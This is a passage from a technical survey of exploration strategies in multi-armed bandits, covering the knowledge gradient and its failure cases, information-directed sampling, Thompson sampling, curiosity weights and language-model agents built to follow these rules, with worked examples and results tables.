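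### Exploration without a bonus: the 2025 experiments

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions for exploration to emerge from reward alone. The environment must repeat itself, so that early discoveries remain useful; the agent must have a memory; and training must give early actions credit for later rewards.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to predict the value of each action, and had it always take the action with the highest predicted value. The tasks were a bandit with three levers and Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, where the agent earns a reward of 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. In both, the environment stayed the same for an average of 30 episodes before a new one replaced it. On the bandit, the agent scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling scored 0.61, on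 a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an agent that knows the best action.

Rentschler and Roberts then weakened one condition at a time.

| Set-up | Three levers | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 30 episodes, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Blocks of 10 episodes | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Blocks of 1 episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
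| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | Not reported |
| No credit for later episodes | Little change | 0.41 |

The results for repetition and memory are what the theory predicts. If the environment changes after every episode, or the agent forgets what it has seen, information from one episode has no value in the next. But the scores measure reward, and an agent that explored a lot would also score badly under those conditions, so they are only indirect evidence of how much the agent explored. The title also overstates the result, because the model was trained on data from an agent that explored by acting at random.

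The last row is surprising because an agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to give anything up for information, yet the bandit agent did about as well without credit for later rewards as with it. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent's predictions vary almost randomly when it has little experience, so always taking the highest one works like Thompson sampling. They support this by showing that its choices start out varied and become more predictable with experience, but they have not established the mechanism.

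If they are right, this agent tries different levers because its predictions are unsettled, not because it has calculated the value of information, and it stops when its predictions settle. The argument that an agent will stop exploring once information is no longer worth gathering wouldn't apply to it, even though its designers gave it no curiosity bonus.

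## Looking one step ahead: the knowledge gradient and why it stops too early

When exact planning takes too long, an agent can estimate the value of an observation by assuming it will be the last one and calculating how much the result would improve the choice the agent must then keep until the end. This rule, the knowledge gradient, is usually quick to compute because it looks only one step ahead instead of searching the whole tree of future beliefs.

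### Two versions of the rule

Suppose that the agent's estimate of the average payoff of option x is μ_x, and that an observation would change its estimates to μ′. The knowledge gradient of x is

ν_x = E[ max_y μ′_y ] − max_y μ_y,

where the expectation is over the possible results of observing x once.

A laboratory that tests compounds before choosing one to manufacture cares only about the final winner. It should test the compound with the highest ν_x. An agent that also earns reward from every pull should choose the option with the highest

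μ_x + H ν_x,

where H is the weight of all the later pulls. Without discounting, H is the number of pulls that will remain after this one. With a discount factor γ and no deadline, it is γ/(1 − γ), or 99 for γ = 0.99.

The rule works well on the first pair of levers, in which A always gave 0.6 and B was equally likely to pay on 80% or 20% of pulls. A success on B raises its expected reward to 0.68, which is 0.08 more than A's. Since a success has a probability of 1/2, the knowledge gradient of B is 0.04. A's is zero because the agent already knows what A pays. With H later pulls, the agent tries B if 0.5 + 0.04H is more than 0.6, so it needs at least three. Full planning gave the same answer. The rule slightly underestimates the value of the information, though. With two later pulls, it gives 0.08 instead of 0.096 because it doesn't account for the agent's option of returning to A after a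 second pull of B.

*Optimal Learning* (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018) gives a larger example. A laboratory has normally distributed beliefs about five options, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Option | Estimated payoff | Standard deviation of the belief | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 22 | 3 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 24 | 5 | 0.573 |
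| 4 | 26 | 3 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 28 | 4 | 0.749 |

For each option, let σ̃ be the standard deviation of the change that one measurement would make to its estimate, and let d be the gap between that option and its best rival, divided by σ̃. Then

ν = σ̃ [ φ(d) − d Φ(−d) ],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For option 3, σ̃ is 4.90 and the gap is 4, so d is 0.816 and the knowledge gradient is 4.90 × 0.117 = 0.573. Option 3 is more worth measuring than option 4, even though its estimate is lower, because the laboratory is less sure about it. Option 5 is the most worth measuring because it leads by only 2, and a bad result could show that option 4 is the better choice.

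According to Princeton University's account of its research on the knowledge gradient, a 2008 paper by Frazier, Powell and Dayanik established two guarantees for choosing the best option when beliefs are normally distributed. The rule is optimal if only one measurement remains, which is true by construction, and it finds the best option in the limit as the number of measurements grows. Powell and Ryzhov add that with only two options, the rule is optimal for any number of measurements.

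### A first pull that is worth nothing

The rule fails on the second pair of levers. One success raises B's expected reward only to 0.464, which is still below A's 0.5, so the knowledge gradient of B is exactly zero. The scores are therefore 0.5 for A and 0.35 for B, whatever the value of H. The agent pulls A, learns nothing from it, and faces the same decision next time, so it never tries B.

This agent will forever receive an average of 0.05 less reward per pull than it would with perfect information. With γ = 0.99, the expected return is 50 for always pulling A, 53.7 for the Bayes-optimal policy, and 55 with perfect information.

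Greater patience doesn't help, because the gain that H multiplies is zero. A single success can put B ahead only if B's probability of being good is already above 1/4. An agent that starts above this threshold can still give up too soon. If the prior is 0.3 and the horizon is long, the agent tries B but abandons it as soon as failures outnumber successes by one. It abandons a good B this way one time in three, however patient it is. A Bayes-optimal agent, by contrast, made such mistakes less often as it became more patient.

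The agent stops exploring only because it underestimates the value of learning. Information-directed sampling avoids this mistake because it counts the 0.12 bits that the first pull reveals about which lever is better.

The guarantees for normal beliefs still hold, because a measurement with normal error has no highest possible value. Any option about which the agent is uncertain could produce a result extreme enough to change the choice, so its knowledge gradient is positive. By contrast, one pull of a lever that pays at most 1 can raise the lever's estimate by only a limited amount. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, show exactly when the knowledge gradient is zero. This happens if an option is behind and even its best possible result would not put it ahead, or if it is the leader and even its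 worst possible result would not put it behind.

The proof of the long-run guarantee for correlated normal beliefs depends on this difference. Frazier and colleagues show that once no single measurement has any value, the agent is already doing as well as if it knew every payoff exactly. That step fails for levers A and B, because two pulls have value even though no single pull does.

A positive value can also be too small to matter to an agent that collects rewards while it learns. Powell and Ryzhov mention that a knowledge gradient may be as low as 10⁻¹⁰. A laboratory choosing a winner only has to compare such values with one another, but an agent that gives up 0.1 of reward on each exploratory trial would need a billion later pulls to recover the loss from one trial.

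The knowledge gradient can also be zero for every option at once. In a clinical example from Powell and Ryzhov, the leading treatment of five has about 268 successes and 34 failures, while another has 2 successes and 11 failures. No single patient's result could change which treatment leads, so all five knowledge gradients are zero and the rule gives no reason to test one treatment instead of another. The leader is probably the best, but the treatment with only 2 successes may have been unlucky in its few trials. A few hundred more trials might reveal this, but the rule can't take that into account.

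### Choosing a lever that is worse for earning and learning

Edwards and colleagues found that the knowledge gradient sometimes pulls what they call a dominated lever. A lever is dominated if another lever has a higher expected reward and the agent has less data about that other lever. Pulling the dominated lever gives up reward now and leaves the more uncertain lever unexplored. The Gittins index policy never does this.

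Suppose an agent's beliefs about lever 1 are equivalent to having seen one success in three pulls, and its beliefs about lever 2 to having seen one success in four. Lever 1 has the higher expected reward, 0.333 compared with 0.25, and the agent is also more uncertain about it.

- A failure on lever 1 would lower its estimate to 1/4, level with lever 2, and a success would leave it in front. Neither result changes the choice, so its knowledge gradient is zero.
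- A success on lever 2 would raise its estimate to 2/5, ahead of lever 1 by 1/15. This has a probability of 1/4, so its knowledge gradient is 1/60.

Lever 2 therefore scores higher whenever H is more than 5, which means a discount factor above 0.83. At γ = 0.9, lever 2 scores 0.40 and lever 1 scores 0.33.

If lever 2 then pays, the agent abandons it, although an optimal agent would stay with a lever that has just paid. Lever 2's estimate is now 0.4, and one failure would only bring it level with lever 1, so its knowledge gradient falls to zero. A success on lever 1 would now change the choice, which raises lever 1's score to 0.63.

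More generally, suppose that two levers have the same number of successes Σ, lever 1 has n pulls and lever 2 has m more. The agent chooses the dominated lever 2 if

n > (m + 1)Σ and H > m(n + m + 1) / (n − (m + 1)Σ).

The first condition is easiest to meet when successes are rare. If a lever's estimate is below 1/2, a success moves it further than a failure does, so a trailing lever can overtake the leader more easily than the leader can fall back. Edwards and colleagues prove that errors of this kind exist whenever rewards have a lower limit. With normally distributed rewards, upward and downward results are symmetrical, and the rule never chooses a dominated lever.

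They propose three repairs. The first forbids the agent from pulling dominated levers. The second values information about the leader by the chance that the leader rises by more than its gap over its rival, rather than the chance that it falls behind that rival. The third gives each lever its own index, defined like the Gittins index except that the agent gets only one trial before making a final choice.

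None of these repairs makes the agent try lever B, because all three only improve its use of a single result, and it needs to consider two. B isn't dominated, and the second repair changes only the score of the leader, A, about which there is nothing to learn. B's one-trial index can never exceed 0.464, the expected reward of B after one success. At γ = 0.99 the index is 0.461, which is below A's 0.5 and well below B's true Gittins index of 0.698.

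### How much the errors cost

Edwards and colleagues compared these rules with the Gittins index policy on levers that either pay or don't. In their first test, each lever's chance of paying was initially equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the discount factor ranged from 0.9 to 0.99. With two levers, always pulling the one that looked best lost between 0.64% and 1.77% of the optimal return, and the knowledge gradient and its repairs all lost less. The one-trial index did well at lower discount factors but less well at higher ones, where an approximation to the Gittins index did best. Forbidding dominated levers helped when there were two levers but made almost no difference with ten, because at least one of the ten usually looked more likely than not to pay.

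These losses are small because the prior makes a single result highly informative. The knowledge gradient did much worse when rewards were rarer. It fell behind the policy that never explores deliberately when γ was 0.98 and the priors implied average reward rates as low as one pull in eleven. Much of the loss came from pulling dominated levers. The researchers conclude that the unmodified rule is unlikely to suit direct mail or web advertising, where few people respond.

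Thompson sampling did even worse in the first test, losing 1.3% to 4% with two levers and 6% to 15% with ten. It explores well in the long run but gives up too much early reward when the future is heavily discounted. An agent that beats Thompson sampling over a short horizon, as Rentschler and Roberts's language model did, may therefore still be some way from optimal.

With normal rewards, the evidence is more mixed. The summary from Princeton University reports that the knowledge gradient closely matches the Gittins index and slightly outperforms the best available approximation to it. Edwards and colleagues respond that this approximation is poor in the early pulls, which matter most under discounting. When they tested the knowledge gradient against stronger rules, no single rule was best. The knowledge gradient did well when each observation was very informative and was weakest at moderate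 noise, where the agent needs to think several observations ahead.

They also tested ten levers with related payoffs, so pulling one gave evidence about the others. A version of the rule that used these relations to choose a lever earned less than a version that ignored them, and they could not explain why. Powell and Ryzhov report that using the relations does better when the goal is to choose a final winner. The method has had successes on such problems, including a search through 87,000 possible drug combinations with a few hundred experiments.

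### When it pays to ignore some of the options

One measurement may be worth almost nothing even if several are valuable. Powell and Ryzhov consider an option whose estimated value is 5 below that of the leading option, where the agent's belief has a standard deviation of 1.5. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, each extra measurement adds less than the one before. If the error's standard deviation is 2.5, the total value of the measurements barely rises at first, then climbs steeply, and then shows diminishing returns. By their formula, ten of these measurements are worth about five million times as much as one. Such increasing returns are an instance of a general result by Radner and Stiglitz.

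This affects how an agent should divide its measurement budget. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, a 2010 paper by Peter Frazier and Warren Powell, shows that when an agent has the same beliefs about many options, it is often better to ignore some of them completely than to measure them all equally. The options' true payoffs can still differ.

Suppose the agent has 50 options and 50 measurements. If measurements are accurate, it should measure each option once, because measuring more options gives it a better chance of finding an exceptional one. If the measurement error has 16 times the variance of the payoffs, it should pick eight options at random and divide the measurements among them.

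The reason is that the agent has to trade off how many options it considers against how well it can tell them apart. If it spends 50 noisy measurements on 50 options, one each, the option that looks best is mostly the one with the luckiest error. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the option it chooses is on average 0.55 better than a typical one. Spending the same 50 measurements on only eight options raises this to 0.75, even though the best of all 50 is probably among the 42 it ignores. An agent can therefore be right to leave most of its options unexamined while it is still gathering information.

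Increasing returns also weaken the guarantees for the knowledge gradient over a limited number of measurements. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, prove that it achieves at least 63% of the best possible expected result if the value of measuring an option never rises as data accumulate. They also prove that this condition can fail for every set of independent normal beliefs with noisy measurements. The condition fails for levers A and B because the first pull of B is worth nothing, but after one success the next pull is worth 0.045 per later pull.

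### Valuing several measurements together

Frazier and Powell's repair is a rule called KG(*), which is based on the value of measuring the same option repeatedly. For each option, the agent calculates the value of n measurements, divides it by n, and chooses the n that gives the highest value per measurement. It then measures the option with the highest value per measurement and recalculates.

For lever B, the best number of trials is two. Two trials are worth 1/64 per later pull, an average of 1/128 per trial, and no larger number of trials has a higher average. The value of trying B is no longer zero, so the agent can discover that B is good.

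The repair assumes that the agent has enough measurements left to complete the block. If the best number for an option is twenty measurements and only five remain, its average value is misleading. Powell and Ryzhov therefore suggest replacing the calculated number with one that the designer tunes in simulation to suit the budget. This works only if the simulator resembles the real problem.

A fixed block also ignores the agent's option to stop partway through. An agent that must commit to two trials of B tries it only when at least 22 pulls remain, while an agent that plans fully needs only ten. An agent using the block rule also gives up on B sooner. When γ = 0.99 and the first pull of B fails, no block of further trials is expected to gain more than it loses, so the agent returns to A for good. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls B again because it can quit if the second pull fails too. The probability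 of abandoning a good B is 1/3 under the block rule and 1/9 under the optimal policy, while the plain knowledge gradient never tries B.

The expected improvement rule errs in the other direction, because it values a measurement as if it would reveal an option's true payoff exactly. For lever B, that gives the value of perfect information, 0.05 per later pull. An agent using this figure instead of the knowledge gradient would try B even with only five pulls left, which is too few to justify it. With γ = 0.99, it would keep trying until failures outnumbered successes by three instead of two. It would waste some pulls on bad levers, but it would not overlook B.

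Repeating one measurement also doesn't help when the value comes from combining different ones. Suppose that an agent can pay 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if two hidden coins show the same face. Without looking, it would expect to lose 0.1 by betting, so it declines. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a match at 1/2, however many times the agent looks at it. Seeing both would be worth 0.2, because the agent could bet only when they match. The block rule counts only repeated looks at the same coin, so it gives each coin a value of zero, and the agent declines the bet without looking at either.

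## Learning about the best action or about the world: information-directed sampling

A single success on lever B cannot change the agent's next choice, but it makes B more likely to be the better lever. The knowledge gradient assigns no value to this partial progress. Information-directed sampling does, because it weighs how much an observation reveals about which action is best against the reward the agent gives up to get it.

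### Regret per bit

Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, build the rule from two quantities. Δ(a) is the expected regret of taking action a once. g(a) is the information gain of a about the best action, meaning the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's probabilities over which action is best. The agent may choose at random, so let π be a probability distribution over actions, and let Δ(π) and g(π) be the averages under it. The agent uses the π that minimises the information ratio

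Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π).

Under this rule the agent accepts large regret only if it expects to learn a lot. Russo and Van Roy prove that a mixture of at most two actions always achieves the minimum, so a program only has to compare pairs of actions.

One of their examples is the second pair of levers, in which A pays 1 on half of all pulls and B pays on 3/4 or 1/4 of them. With a prior of 0.2 that B is good, an agent that knew the truth would expect 0.55 per pull. The expected regret is therefore 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B. Pulling A reveals nothing, and pulling B reveals 0.12 bits. If the agent pulls B with probability q, the information ratio is

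(0.05 + 0.15q)² / 0.12q,

which is lowest at q = 1/3. The agent therefore tries B about once in three pulls.

The randomness is essential here. Pulling A leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, so an agent that always makes the same choice from the same beliefs will pull A forever after pulling it once. Russo and Van Roy point out that such an agent must either ignore B for some priors, even when B is good, or keep pulling B forever, even when B is bad.

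Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, also relies on randomness. Each time, the agent draws a possible world from its posterior and takes the action that is best in that world. It therefore takes each action with the probability that the action is best, so here it pulls B with probability 0.2. It doesn't calculate regret or information, which makes it very fast. Its information ratio in this example is 0.26, only slightly worse than the minimum of 0.24.

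### Actions that are useful only for what they reveal

Thompson sampling does much worse if the most informative action has no chance of being the best one. In another example from Russo and Van Roy, one of K ordinary actions pays 1 and the others pay 0. An extra action pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the action that pays 1. The extra action is never the best because it pays at most 1/2, but the amount identifies the best action. A payment of 0.05, for example, means that action 10 pays 1.

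Suppose K is 64 and each ordinary action is equally likely to win. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action. It tries the ordinary ones in random order and fails 31.5 times on average before it finds the winner. The extra action reveals all 6 bits needed to identify the winner, while an ordinary one reveals 0.12 bits on average. Information-directed sampling takes the extra action once and then always takes the winner, so its total expected regret is below 1 however large K is.

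This example shows a weakness of Thompson sampling more than a strength of information-directed sampling. The extra action has an average reward of 0.037, compared with 0.016 for an untried ordinary action, so even an agent that considered only its next reward would choose the extra action. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, describe a case without this flaw. A robot has to deliver a parcel to an office in an unfamiliar building, and it can use one trip to read the directory, which is never on the best route. With 64 equally likely offices and no reward for reading, the information ratio is 1/6 for the directory and more than 8 for guessing an office. Under Thompson sampling, the robot would try one office after another.

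A shop that doesn't know a customer's type faces a similar problem. Suppose its shelf has ten spaces, there are 100 types of customer, and each product suits one type. With Thompson sampling, the shop guesses a type and fills all ten spaces with products for it, as it would if it knew the type. With information-directed sampling, it displays products for ten different types. Russo and Van Roy show that this finds the right type about ten times as fast when customers almost always pick a product that suits them, if one is on the shelf.

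The rule can also combine pieces of information that are useless individually. Suppose that one of 64 switches is live. The agent can take a safe reward of 1/2 or press any set of n switches, which earns a reward of 1/n if the set includes the live one. Pressing half of the switches halves the number of candidates but doesn't immediately give the agent a better option than the safe reward. The knowledge gradient therefore assigns value only to pressing a single switch, so it checks the switches one by one. Information-directed sampling halves the candidates each time and finds the live switch in six steps.

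It still looks only one observation ahead, though, so it has the same trouble as the block rule with the bet on two hidden coins, where seeing one coin gives no information about whether to bet. An agent trying to learn the state of the coins would gain one bit from each look. Learning about the world can therefore sometimes help an agent with its task when learning about the best action one step at a time does not.

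### The customer's whole ranking

More often, the problem with learning about the world is that most of it doesn't matter. Russo and Van Roy imagine a shop that, in every round, can display any number of its n products to the same customer, who picks their favourite of those on display. The shop earns 1 if that is the customer's favourite of all n products, 1/2 if it is their second favourite, 1/3 if their third, and so on. The shop doesn't know the customer's ranking, but it doesn't need to, because displaying every product always earns 1.

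Suppose the shop has 100 products and maximises its expected reward plus 0.2 for each bit of information about the ranking. It first displays everything, which earns 1 and reveals the customer's favourite. Displaying everything again would earn another 1 and reveal nothing. If the shop leaves out the favourite, it earns 1/2 but learns which of the other 99 products comes second. This provides log₂ 99 = 6.6 bits, which add 1.33 to the reward, for a total of 1.83.

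The shop therefore starts experimenting when it already has the best possible display. If it leaves out each favourite as it finds it, it continues until

0.2 log₂(101 − k) < 1 − 1/k,

where k is the number of the round. This first happens in round 71. By then the shop has spent 69 rounds on worse displays, lost about 65 in reward, and learned the order of the customer's top 70 products, which would be useful only if the task changed.

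Information-directed sampling displays everything in every round. The shop is certain which display is best, so it can learn nothing more about that from any observation. In this situation, the version of the rule in *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) takes the action with the lowest expected regret.

### The information budget

The agent's initial uncertainty about the best action limits how much it can ever learn about it. Let H₁ be the entropy of its initial probabilities over which action is best, and H_t the entropy before round t. By definition, the information gain in round t is the expected value of H_t − H_{t+1}. When we add up T rounds, all the terms cancel except the first and last:

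Σ_t E[g_t] = H₁ − E[H_{T+1}] ≤ H₁.

The last step holds because entropy is never negative. If ten actions are equally likely to be best, the budget is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

A single observation can still make the agent less certain. A success on lever B raises the entropy from 0.72 to 0.99 bits, because the agent had been fairly confident that A was better. A failure is more likely and lowers the entropy to 0.39 bits, so the average entropy falls.

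The budget also limits regret. If the information ratio is never above some number λ, then Δ_t ≤ √(λ g_t) in every round, so the agent can lose a lot in a round only if it expects to learn a lot. For a given total gain, the sum of these square roots is greatest when the gain is the same in every round. This gives

expected regret over T rounds ≤ √(λ H₁ T).

Russo and Van Roy prove that information-directed sampling keeps the ratio at or below K/2 for K actions, if rewards vary by at most 1 and entropy is measured in nats (natural logarithms). With 10 levers and 1,000 rounds, λ is 5 and H₁ is at most ln 10 = 2.30, so the expected regret is at most √(5 × 2.30 × 1,000), or about 107. If each lever's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, pulling levers at random would give an expected regret of about 409.

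The rule did much better than its guarantee when Russo and Van Roy simulated this problem.

| Rule | Average regret | Median | Exceeded in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 13.3 | 35.6 |
| Block version of the knowledge gradient (approximate) | 18.4 | 8.7 | 46.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 25.3 | 46.4 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 11.9 | 159.0 |

The plain knowledge gradient had a lower median regret than information-directed sampling, but it sometimes settled on a poor lever and lost a great deal. Both versions of the knowledge gradient also had an advantage because they were given the number of rounds, 1,000. The bound of 107 applies to both information-directed sampling and Thompson sampling, so it can't explain why information-directed sampling did better. Information-directed sampling was much slower, taking about 11 milliseconds per decision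 compared with 0.025 for Thompson sampling.

The budget for information about the whole world is also finite if the prior over worlds has finite entropy. The same cancellation works, and Russo and Van Roy derive a similar regret bound with the entropy of the world in place of H₁. In the lever example, both budgets are 0.72 bits because the only unknown is whether B is good. They can also be very different, as in the product example, where the ranking of 100 products contains log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits and the identity of the best display contains none. If many actions are almost equally good, even information about which one is best can include a lot of useless detail, which is a reason to look for a good-enough action instead.

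The shop wasted 69 rounds because it combined a large budget with a fixed rate for trading regret against bits. Suppose that it had used the information ratio instead, but still counted information about the whole ranking. Once it knew a display with no regret, experimenting with probability q would have a ratio of qΔ²/g, where Δ and g are the regret and information gain of the experiment. This ratio falls towards zero as q does, so the shop would stop experimenting. Even with the ratio, an agent with the larger budget can still pursue irrelevant facts while it is unsure which action is best.

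### Why a finite budget has no end date

Exploration can continue forever on a finite budget, because infinitely many gains can have a finite sum, as in 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + .... For example, as lever B's failures accumulate, each pull of B is expected to reveal less, but always something. If o is the odds that B is good, information-directed sampling pulls B with probability o/(1 − o) when o is below 1/2.

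| Lead of failures over successes | Chance that B is good | Information gain from B (bits) | Probability of pulling B | Reward given up per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.123 | 1/3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.055 | 1/11 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.021 | 1/35 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.007 | 1/107 | 34 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.002 | 1/323 | 102 |

The last column is the expected reward that the agent gives up by pulling B instead of A, divided by the information gain. Each additional failure roughly triples both this ratio and the average wait before the next pull of B. If B is bad, the number of times the agent pulls it grows roughly logarithmically with time. Unlike a Bayes-optimal agent with discounted rewards, which sometimes abandons a good B permanently, this agent never does, but it also never stops seeking information.

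Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, compare two coin problems that show how the source of information affects regret. In the first, lever A is a fair coin and lever B is a coin with an unknown bias. Even the optimal policy's regret grows without limit, as the logarithm of the horizon. In the second, one coin wins with probability θ and the other with probability 1 − θ, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Starting from an even prior, the optimal regret approaches a limit of 1/(4θ − 2), which is 5 for a 55% coin and a 45% coin. Each flip is equally informative about both coins, so the agent picks the one that looks better and never has to give up reward to learn.

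They also adapt the rule to discounted rewards by adding a term for the agent's remaining uncertainty to the information gain. The fair coin then has a finite information ratio, and exploration can end. With γ = 0.99, an agent using the standard form of their formula pulls lever B with probability 0.21 at first and abandons it once failures outnumber successes by one. Under the optimal policy, it would wait until they outnumber successes by two. Hirling and colleagues similarly find that the standard rule is generally too greedy. A version that gives more weight to information usually did better, though it sometimes explored too much. Discounting therefore brings back satiation, but the agent may permanently miss a good lever.

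Information-directed sampling is usually designed to keep regret low, which is the wrong objective for a designer who wants exploration to end at a chosen level of confidence. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) distinguishes these two goals.

### A fixed price per bit

The simplest alternative to the ratio is a weighted sum, in which the agent maximises its expected next reward plus w times the information gain about the best action. The second term is a curiosity bonus that falls to zero once the agent knows which action is best.

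In the lever example, such an agent pulls B as long as w is greater than the value in the last column of the table. If w is 1, it never tries B. If w is 2, it tries B but stops once failures outnumber successes by one, and if w is 4, it stops once they outnumber successes by two. These agents permanently abandon a good B with probability 1, 1/3 and 1/9 respectively. If B is bad, the agent does stop sacrificing reward to explore, because the value in that column eventually exceeds any fixed w.

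With a fixed w, the agent gives up at most w units of reward per bit it expects to gain, so its total expected loss is at most w times its information budget. For w = 4 and a budget of 0.72 bits, that limit is 2.9. For the shop that wanted the whole ranking, the limit was 0.2 × 525 = 105, and it gave up 65. Information-directed sampling has no such limit because the reward it gives up per bit keeps rising, although it gives up reward less and less often. A finite information budget therefore guarantees a finite total loss only if the loss per bit is also limited.

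Choosing w is difficult. A value of 4 per bit is too high for an agent with five pulls left and too low for one with a million. Full Bayesian planning avoids this choice by calculating what the information will be worth over the remaining pulls.

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study how large the weight must be in active inference, a theory of behaviour in which an agent chooses actions by combining information gain with expected cost. They call the weight on information "curiosity" and write it β. It is sufficient if, in every round,

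β ≥ min_x E[cost of x] / (information gain of x),

where x is any observation the agent could make. In other words, at least one observation must be worth its expected cost at the price β.

They prove that sufficient curiosity leads the agent to the truth if two other conditions hold. The prior must have finite entropy H₀, and the wrong hypotheses must predict a higher cost than the true one, by an average of at least A. The expected probability on wrong hypotheses then falls to ε within β̄H₀/(Aε) rounds, where β̄ is the largest curiosity weight used. The proof uses the information budget, since each round's cost is at most β̄ times its information gain and the gains add up to at most H₀. A second theorem bounds regret for smooth objectives. Both bounds get worse as the weight rises, so curiosity beyond the sufficient level doesn't improve the guarantees.

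Their experiments fit this picture, though most averaged only five runs. In a problem with six possible hidden states, Li and colleagues tried weights of 2, 0.8 and 0.05 and found that the agent learned the state reliably only with enough curiosity. In a one-dimensional optimisation problem with weights from 0.3 to 6, large weights increased regret because the agent explored more than it needed to.

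In the lever example, if cost means expected regret, the condition requires β to be at least 1.6 per bit at the start, 4.2 when failures lead by one, and 12 when they lead by two. If B is bad, no fixed weight is enough to keep meeting the condition. An agent that kept raising its weight to meet it would pull B in every round, even as it became almost certain that B was bad. The agent therefore could not both keep this guarantee of reaching the truth and become satiated. Li and colleagues suggest starting with a large weight and reducing it as the agent becomes more confident. This is sensible for limiting regret, but here it would eventually violate their condition. They say that their conditions may be stricter than necessary, and that how to adjust the weight over time remains an open problem.

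### Four rounds in a simulated laboratory

*Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (Kobiela and Gutmann, 2026) compares several of these rules on two problems from synthetic biology. In the first, the agent chooses how strongly to activate a foreign gene in bacteria so that they produce as much fluorescent protein as possible. Too much activation overloads the cells, and the best level depends on three unknown properties of the system. In the second, the agent sets three properties of a genetic circuit to make it oscillate regularly at a target frequency.

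The agent used the rule being tested for three rounds, then chose the action with the highest expected reward in the fourth. The information rules measured only information about which action was best. Under the look-ahead rule, a relative of the knowledge gradient, the agent chose the experiment that would most improve its next decision and ignored any reward it would lose by running the experiment.

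| Rule for the first three rounds | Protein: total regret | Protein: final regret | Circuit: round 1 | Circuit: round 2 | Circuit: round 3 | Circuit: final regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | 0.97 | 0.111 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.31 | 0.027 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Information gain | 6.62 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| One-step look-ahead | 6.09 | 0.007 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
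| Information-directed sampling | 0.89 | 0.013 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

On the protein problem, the agent that sought only information had slightly more total regret than one that chose its first three experiments at random, which had a regret of 6.11. The information it sought was relevant, but it ignored the regret incurred in getting it. Information-directed sampling had less than a seventh as much regret and ended with a design almost as good. Always choosing the highest expected reward led to little regret during the experiments but the worst final design, because the agent tended to repeat experiments from which it learned little.

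The circuit results show the same pattern round by round. The method that only seeks information still had a regret of 0.55 in round 3, and its regret fell to 0.05 only because the researchers switched it to a different rule for the last round. The differences in final regret on this problem are small compared with the statistical error, and so is the advantage of information-directed sampling over choosing the highest expected reward. If only the final design matters, and not the failed experiments before it, seeking information alone is reasonable. It had the lowest average final regret in a harder version of the circuit problem that allowed only one experiment before the final choice.

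### Language models as the parts of the rule

Researchers have also used language models to carry out the steps of these rules. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) builds a Thompson-sampling agent from three language models. One keeps a written summary of what the agent has learned and what is still uncertain, another uses the summary to write a plausible guess about the environment, and the third chooses actions as if the guess were true. One test task was a combination lock with three different digits, which allows 720 possible codes. The agent has eight attempts, and for each digit it tries, it is told whether the digit is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code, or isn't in the code. The agent found codes more efficiently than earlier designs for language agents, although its instructions didn't tell it to explore.

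Liu and colleagues describe a version for information-directed sampling in which one model estimates each action's regret and another estimates its information gain. An ordinary program then finds the mixture of actions with the lowest information ratio. In a code-guessing game, this agent came closer to the Bayes-optimal policy than the Thompson-sampling agent did.

The difference comes from what each agent does with a digit it already knows. Suppose an agent has found the first digit of the code. Thompson sampling only tries codes that could be correct, so it enters the known digit again and can test only two new ones. The information-directed agent tests three new digits, even though that code cannot open the lock, and works out their order later. Liu and colleagues call this experiment preliminary because it covered only one game.

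An agent of this kind may not be as satiable as the theory suggests, because the information budget assumes exact Bayesian updating. Arumugam and Griffiths tested their Thompson-sampling agent on a task about swimming up a river. In a version with four positions, the agent kept giving noticeable probability to impossible movements and nonexistent rewards, even after evidence that should have ruled them out. If a written summary never quite rules such things out, the models that use it can keep estimating that there is more to learn.

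## Settling for good enough: how a tolerance limits what is worth learning

An agent with many actions to choose from may never identify the best one, although it could quickly find one that is nearly as good. The economist Herbert Simon called settling for such an option satisficing. A designer can make an agent satisfice by setting its learning target to a good-enough action instead of the best one.

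### Levers without end

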